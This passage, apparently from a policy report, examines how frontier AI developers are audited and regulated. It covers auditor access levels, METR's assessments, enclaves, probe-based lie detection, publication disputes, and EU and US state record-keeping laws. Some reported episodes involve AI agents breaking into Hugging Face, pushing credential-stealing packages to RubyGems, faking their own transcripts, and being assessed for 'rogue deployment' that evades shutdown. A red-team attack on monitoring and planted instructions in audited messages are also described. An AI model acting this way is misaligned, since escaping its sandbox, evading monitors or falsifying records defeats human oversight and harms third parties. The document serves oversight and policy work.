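| 3. High | Also full access to models and training data, detailed compute accounts, internal messages about safety, and anything else the auditors ask to examine | Several years | Most concealment; major hidden training runs; seriously false statements | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
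| 4. Very high | Also tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure, hardware samples, and facilities at short notice | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For these developers, secrecy and staff time are more serious obstacles to level 2 than money, since $1 million is less than 1% of the cost of the hypothetical $139 million training run described earlier.

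Level 2 was supposed to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect secrets and agreed on standard methods. The nearest example is METR's work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

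That matches the duration of a level 2 audit and much of its access. But METR was investigating how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated the rate at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 2 audit, the auditor instead repeats the company's own tests of a model and confirms that the company followed its release gate.

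Other work at the same company remained at level 1. In September, METR (2026) published a review of Claude Mythos 5.1 that relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of API access.

Auditors got level 2 access a few months late, at one developer and for one subject. They still lacked standard methods in October, when Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) described a field without agreed standards for independent reviews.

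Anthropic has also taken a step towards level 3. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. But level 3 also requires that auditors can examine anything they choose, that someone other than the company pays them, and that an oversight body can read their full report and inspect their work.

### Internal audit

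Internal auditors can usually read more of a company's records than any outsider, because the company risks less by giving them access. Internal audit dates to the 1930s and is standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes a plan of audits for the board to approve and reports the results directly to the board, so managers can't suppress findings about their own departments.

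This reporting line might have helped OpenAI's board, which had little confidence in the information it received, according to testimony by former director Tasha McCauley. An internal audit unit would have given the directors a source that did not depend on management. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking frontier developers' governance and controls as a whole. Outside reviews mostly covered particular model abilities, and security certificates covered particular controls.

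The company can staff the unit in three ways. An in-house team keeps secrets within the company, but it may hesitate to criticise its employer and needs specialists who are hard to hire. An outside firm is likely to be more independent, but more outsiders handle the secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and controls how much each one sees.

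How often to audit depends partly on how quickly the findings go out of date. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards and developers keep changing the model. Logging, access controls and security monitoring change more slowly, and the board's responsibilities change slowest. A company could therefore review its governance once a year, check its security controls every quarter and use software to check each release against its approval at the time of release. Audits of models also cause the most disruption, since they can delay a release and may require staff to repeat tests.

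Reporting to the board does not make internal auditors independent of the company. The company still pays them, and directors may want a quick release as much as managers do. Gomez and colleagues repeat a warning by Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit at AI developers, that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led organisations. If a founder dominates the board, the auditors report to the person they may need to criticise. An outside auditor could look for signs of this by asking which audits the board removed from the plan and what the company changed after each critical finding.

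### Ways to open a record without giving it away

A company can let an auditor learn from a confidential record in several ways without handing over a copy. Each gives the company some protection but makes the auditor's work harder.

**Tiered access** gives different readers different amounts of detail. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, while the public received a redacted one. METR's review also discussed the redactions, so readers could learn something about what was removed. Auditors can also use tiers among themselves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, or even which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits the damage from a careless remark or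 a disloyal colleague. However, it also means fewer people can check the work, and if one auditor reads the compute logs and another reads the release approvals, neither may notice that the two records conflict.

**Clean rooms** are isolated places, physical or digital, where people can analyse confidential material without taking it away. Companies use them in mergers, when a buyer needs to examine a competitor's prices or contracts before the deal closes. A "clean team" reads the material and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could run searches and calculations on raw logs in such a room and leave with only the results. But someone has to check what leaves, and if that person works for the company, the auditor may have to argue for the release of every table. The auditor also can't easily compare the logs with outside data or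 use software that the room lacks.

**On-site reading** is simpler. The auditor works at the company's offices, on the company's computers, and takes no files home. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff at Anthropic work this way. Working on-site makes large-scale copying difficult, but it can't stop auditors from remembering what they read. It also lets the company see which files they open, and perhaps work out what they suspect. Brundage and colleagues want test environments where the company can't observe or influence the tests, because it might otherwise prepare its models for them.

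According to Reuters, two further restrictions were under discussion in October 2026. Company staff would watch the evaluators as they work, and evaluators at one developer could not work at another at the same time. The second restriction would reduce the risk of leaks between competitors, but four developers would need four teams, in a field with few qualified people, and nobody could compare the companies from the inside.

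**Time and rate limits** end an auditor's access after a set period or cap the amount of data the auditor can open. They protect model weights well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so an auditor limited to one gigabyte a day would take about five and a half years to copy it. But the limits give almost no protection to a training method that fits on one page. Once access ends, the auditor also can't return to a question when new evidence appears. For example, an auditor whose access to Anthropic had ended in July 2026 would have missed the fourth break-in by its models, which staff found in August.

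**Secure enclaves** are protected areas of a chip that keep data encrypted while software works on it. They can protect both sides at once, in roughly this way:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program and on the results it may release.
2. The chip proves to both that it is running that program and no other.
3. The company loads its model or records in encrypted form, and the auditor loads the test questions in the same way.
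4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a way for auditors to question a model without seeing its weights. The company being audited never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them. The pilot used OpenMined's PySyft software on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 it had covered only small systems that no customer used. The pilot is evidence that the software and chips can work together, but not that they can handle a frontier model or years of company records.

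Enclaves suit an auditor who knows exactly what to ask, because a program written in advance checks only for what its programmers expected, while a person reading a file may notice an odd remark and follow it up. A suspicious auditor would also want the enclave in a building that the company does not control, because of physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

AI readers could offer more flexibility. For example, a model could read thousands of confidential messages and report to the auditor only whether any engineer had objected to a test before a release. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI summaries or analyses for information too sensitive to share directly. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, whereas a written summary could easily reveal a trade secret.

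The auditor, however, has to trust the model's answer without seeing the evidence. The model might miss a sarcastic objection or follow an instruction planted in the messages. If it comes from the company under audit, it may also share the faults the auditor is looking for. The auditor could test it by hiding 20 invented objections among the real messages. If the model found all 20, the auditor could be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of similar objections, but real ones might be harder to recognise. A safer arrangement is to have AI search the records and a person with clearance read what it finds. METR's staff at Anthropic partly worked this way, as Anthropic gave them free use of its models, which they used mostly to analyse data.

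### METR's review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the broadest outside review so far, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR tested the companies' models and some public ones, and drew on published research. It then wrote a private report for each company. METR wrote the public report after the companies decided which confidential facts it could disclose.

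METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The evidence about the models' abilities is stronger because METR could test the models itself. For the companies' internal use and monitoring of agents, METR depended much more on what they chose to tell it. Anthropic was the exception, because METR could also draw on a separate project, initiated by an Anthropic employee, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring systems. A company could describe its monitoring honestly and still not mention the kind of fault this attack exposed, because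 it might not know the fault existed.

The terms also affected what METR could publish.

| Term | What it allowed | Consequence for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Silent exit | A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information | A company with bad results could have disappeared from the report without explanation |
| Redaction | A company could remove or anonymise any confidential information about itself | METR mentioned a cut only if it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions |
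| Advance copy | Companies saw a draft one week before publication | METR made small corrections and additions, but did not need the companies' approval |

The companies could not veto the final text, an improvement on some earlier METR reports, which had needed company approval. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It needed good relations with the companies, which influenced the exit option and how hard it fought redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented below the report's summary that evaluators need the relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation.

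METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. That may well be true, but the assessment would still fall between levels 1 and 2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues. METR looked at whole companies and saw confidential information, as level 2 requires, but it spent only about a month on the assessment and accepted much of the information about monitoring without verifying it.

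### What more access is worth

If a company refuses to open its models fully, an auditor may be able to compensate by studying more of their responses or using more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's inner workings each probe had access to, how many of the model's responses it was given, and its size, which determined how much computing it could do.

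One of the probes' three tasks was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Larger probes and more responses helped most. When the probe was large enough, more responses cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the difference between the groups is visible in the model's answers, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

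In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one question as its response to another. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many answers it was trained on. The developer had chosen false answers that looked plausible, so probes could detect them only by using data on the model's inner workings. Probes scored higher when they were given more of this data.

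The remaining task was to detect lies by four language models. Here access and data could partly replace each other:

| What the probe could study | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100 transcripts and one internal layer of the model | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer | 0.98 |

A layer is one stage of the model's calculation. Seeing the layer nearest the output helped a great deal, but each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A company could therefore give the auditor most of the benefit by showing them a small part of its model.

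How much access an audit needs depends on the question the auditors are trying to answer, and extra data sometimes makes up for access they don't have. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could use such measurements to negotiate what each audit needs.

The results are less encouraging for unfamiliar kinds of lies. Probes with the most data and full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. For some kinds, more access to the model lowered the scores, perhaps because the probes had learned details peculiar to the training examples. An auditor at a real company won't know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

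The experiments also differ considerably from a real audit. The first two tasks used small models that the researchers had trained on artificial data, and the third used a standard set of examples. The scores in the table come from repeated runs by researchers who already knew which replies were lies. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to internal documents and logs, but they did not try it. The task with the swapped answers is still a useful warning for anyone who reads company records. If the company chooses what to show and makes it look plausible, more of the same material won't help.

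### Who decides what the public may read

Giving auditors access also leads to disputes over what they may publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks.

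*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, findings and publications, while new ones needed its approval for their reports until they had learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

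Contracts differ in what auditors may publish. Stan mentions one, seen by Reuters, that lets review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. METR did not have that freedom in its November assessment of Anthropic. It controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for them. To show readers what was missing, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

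Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that conclusions alone are not enough. An accountant can certify a company's books because the profession has settled rules for what counts as correct. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. If only a few insiders see the evidence, other researchers can't challenge their judgement or develop better standards.

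Anthropic says it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. This protects its business, but it is also a safety argument for anyone who thinks AI is already developing too quickly, so the two motives are hard to separate. A person experienced in such negotiations told Reuters that the details companies consider crucial trade secrets can be the same ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

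Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. That would let people with the power to act on the evidence see it. It would do less to address Cotra's concern, because directors and officials are unlikely to test the methods as thoroughly as a hundred rival researchers would.

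### Auditors' pay and independence

An auditor who depends on the company for money, access or friendship may soften a finding without being asked. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, though it gets free use of models, which has some value. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty but says such work should not be funded this way, according to a headline linked by Stan.

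Unpaid auditors may still lack independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk.

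METR's record shows more independence than this criticism might suggest. In May 2026, METR said publicly that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. But outsiders cannot know how many criticisms METR decided not to make. Anthropic could even edit METR's summary of the Claude Mythos 5.1 review before METR signed off on it.

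Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction. They also recommend standard contracts, which would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors at level 2 would also need income from a range of sources, so that they could afford to lose a client. A separate body would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

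These measures would make it easier for auditors to deliver bad news, but would not give them a right of access. The promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors is voluntary, and companies can choose whom they admit. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

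## Legal duties to keep records and hand them over

A law can require a developer to produce records even if the developer would rather keep auditors out. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier AI. These laws call for safety policies, risk summaries and incident reports, but mostly let companies delete the logs and transcripts those documents are based on.

The table gives the duties of the largest developers as of December 2026.

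| | EU: AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Records that must exist | Technical documentation, test results, risk reports, incident reports | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports, summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Close to California's, plus a registration statement | Close to California's, plus a registration statement and a yearly audit report |
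| How long the company keeps them | 10 years for model documentation, 5 years for incident records | 5 years for text cut from published documents | Close to California's | 5 years for cut text; the audit report for as long as a model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Who may demand more | The European Commission's AI Office | The Attorney General, through general powers or a lawsuit | The Attorney General and a new state office | The yearly auditor, and the Attorney General in a lawsuit |
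| What the public sees | A summary of the training data; in some cases, summaries of the safety framework and risk report | Framework and release reports, with cuts | Framework and release reports, with cuts | The same, plus the audit report with cuts |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
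| Internal deployment | Uncertain for models that never reach the EU market | Covered, mainly through confidential summaries | Close to California's | Covered, mainly through confidential summaries |

### The European Union

The AI Act has separate record-keeping rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. The maker of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must design it to log events automatically, keep any logs the maker controls for at least six months, and keep technical documentation for ten years. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027.

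Frontier developers fall mainly under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. They must keep up-to-date documentation of each model's design, the origin and selection of its training data, the computing power and energy used in training, and the test results. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and requires developers of such models to assess risks and to document and report serious incidents. The computing threshold in the US state laws is ten times as high.

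A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories keep descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release, and incident records for at least five. They also record the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office. None of the US laws comes as close to requiring a complete file on each release. But a description of an evaluation and its results may not include transcripts, so someone who doubted a score years later might find the report but no record of the runs behind it.

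Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are inadequate, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request API access or the source code. A company that refuses or supplies false information risks a fine, which could be up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Unlike EU competition officials, AI Office officials can't search a company's offices under these provisions.

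The best-known exchange between a developer and the AI Office so far began when OpenAI reported the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Property here seems to mean physical objects, and the break-in damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the code both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but neither can bind a court.

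It is also uncertain whether the Act covers internal models, because it applies to models on the EU market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part. If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the incident.

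In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI describes no formal demand for records and no evaluation by the AI Office in any of these cases. The Office's knowledge of them depended on how OpenAI interpreted the law.

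### California's summaries and incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties fall on large developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists an extra condition for New York, $100 million in computing costs, which appears to come from an earlier version of that state's law.

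A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may cut trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, as long as it explains the cuts and keeps the original text for five years.

That is the law's only retention period. In the example of the model released on 16 March, the developer would have to publish a summary of the risk assessment, but could delete the test transcripts and the note about the crashed test. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, similarly faults all three state laws for requiring incident reports without stating what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence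 Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of any traceability requirement among the California law's gaps.

SB 53 gives careful companies a reason to keep more records. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company accused of lying about its release gate would want complete records to prove its good faith, unless it had skipped the gate, in which case it would be better off without them.

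Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but late changes made the summaries confidential. The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

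The word "any" weakens this duty, because the law sets no minimum for what a company must assess. A developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly, as LawAI points out in its recommendations for amending SB 53. The law also doesn't authorise the Office to share the summaries, even with the federal government.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

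- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If spies copied a developer's most dangerous model but nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would probably not have to report the theft.

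New York and Illinois use the same four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied them to the Hugging Face break-in and found that only the fourth could fit. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking skills in a closed environment, so an attack on a real company was arguably outside what the test was meant to provoke. When they wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. According to LawAI's later account, some agents faked their own transcripts, which makes deception much easier to establish. It is still unclear whether an attack that caused limited financial damage and no injuries demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

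Even when a company must report an incident, it has to disclose little. It must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, provide a "short and plain statement" of what happened and say whether the incident involved internal use. Updates are optional. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know to judge the break-in, such as how secure the test environment was, which instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Most of this information would have to come from logs that the law doesn't require anyone to keep.

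California may change this. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers cases like Hugging Face. LawAI wants developers to report certain events even if they cause no harm, including the theft of unreleased weights, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and a model's escape from its developer's controls. Under its proposal, officials could then demand records and testimony and examine the systems with outside experts, and developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a reporting duty alone gives companies a reason not to look for them.

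### How California could check what it receives

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide describes the law as a division of labour. Companies design their own safety practices, because they know the technology best, and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. According to the guide, the first decisions about how to apply the law are especially important because they will shape its use for years. These include which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

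*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the statute largely supports this argument. It tells the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power to demand the files behind them. The Attorney General can use general investigative powers or sue, as California did with OpenAI in November 2026, but lawsuits are a slow way to check quarterly summaries.

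Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to strengthen AI evaluation and assessment, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services.

The Office could do some checking without new powers by comparing each quarterly summary with the previous one and with the company's system cards and incident reports. If a risk that appeared in one summary vanished from the next without explanation, or if a company reported no internal risks while its system card described agents escaping their controls, officials could ask the company about the discrepancy. They could not require an answer, but they could refer the case to the Attorney General.

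### New York's amended law

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. California's law has no comparable duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed a substantially rewritten version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

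New York's law still differs from California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days. New York will also have a new office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office will enforce some provisions itself and can accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of the state's. Because the department has experience with banks, which already have to keep detailed records, it may be better prepared than most regulators to ask for evidence. The office's rules could matter more than the statute, which does not specify what companies must keep to support their reports.

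### State laws on outside audits

Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a developer's auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, and list the methods and types of information used. The developer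 has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so they may know less than the auditor about the evidence for a finding.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack experience with formal audits.

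SB 315's retention period covers the audit report but not the underlying logs and messages. An auditor who arrives in November to examine a March release may find that the company deleted the relevant messages in April. The auditor could describe the gap in the report, but deleting the messages would not by itself violate the law unless the company's own framework had promised to keep them.

California took a different approach in September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports on two new laws that create a framework for organisations that verify AI systems and a state register of auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards for these organisations. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, AB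 1405 prohibits anyone not on the register from offering or conducting an AI audit. This could affect groups such as METR, depending on how officials define an audit.

California is building a supply of auditors, but neither of its new laws requires a developer to hire one, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois requires audits in 2028 but has no state system for accrediting auditors. Auditors who qualify in California could work in both states. Virginia has only ordered a study of how it might license AI auditors.

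### Whistleblower laws

SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late changes to the bill removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that these changes left too few people protected. A data-centre engineer who noticed an undisclosed training run might fall outside the new rules, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply to employees who report a violation.

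The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act violations, and it protects contractors as well as employees. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it a monthly update, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors don't receive reports that accuse them. An auditor should be able to compare the channel's log with what the directors received, and check whether the company fixed the reported problems.

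### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

At federal level, developers face voluntary commitments and, if they sell shares to the public, securities law.

| | White House Accord | Securities law for listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Records that must exist | A timetable and minimum standards for technical safety controls | Accurate accounts, and evidence that financial controls work |
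| How long they are kept | No set period | Seven years for the financial auditor's working papers; other periods vary |
| Who may demand them | Nobody, by law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| What the public sees | The timetable | Annual and quarterly reports, and prompt notice of some major events |
| Maximum penalty | None | Civil fines; up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation |
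| Internal deployment | Not specified | Only where it matters to investors |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord in September 2026 and in December agreed on its first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, regardless of which records the contract lets the auditor see.

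Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The spending test would cover a well-funded research company with too few customers to reach the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

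Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the current version sets no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The government would then probably hold a dated file on each release that the company could not later rewrite. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

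### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, which brought it under a much older set of record-keeping rules. A listed company must keep accounts that accurately reflect its transactions and maintain internal controls over financial reporting, which are checks meant to prevent or catch serious errors in those accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management assesses these controls every year, and at large companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion. Newly listed companies can wait until their second annual report, so Anthropic's first assessment would normally appear in early 2028.

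The accounts could help with one part of compute accounting because they include spending on chips, data centres and cloud services. A financial auditor also has good reason to check that expensive equipment exists. A developer that wanted to hide 100,000 chips from a safety auditor would have to explain the payments to its financial auditor as well.

Financial auditors are not concerned with what the chips computed. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on computing and labels a secret $139 million training run as customer traffic. Its accounts would still show the correct total, with 0.7% of the computing bill in the wrong category, and few investors would care about that. A skipped safety test would matter even less to the auditor, unless it led to a lawsuit or a loss of customers large enough to affect the accounts.

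Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. If a developer's agents attacked another firm, this rule might not require the developer to disclose the attack, even though it could be more dangerous to the public.

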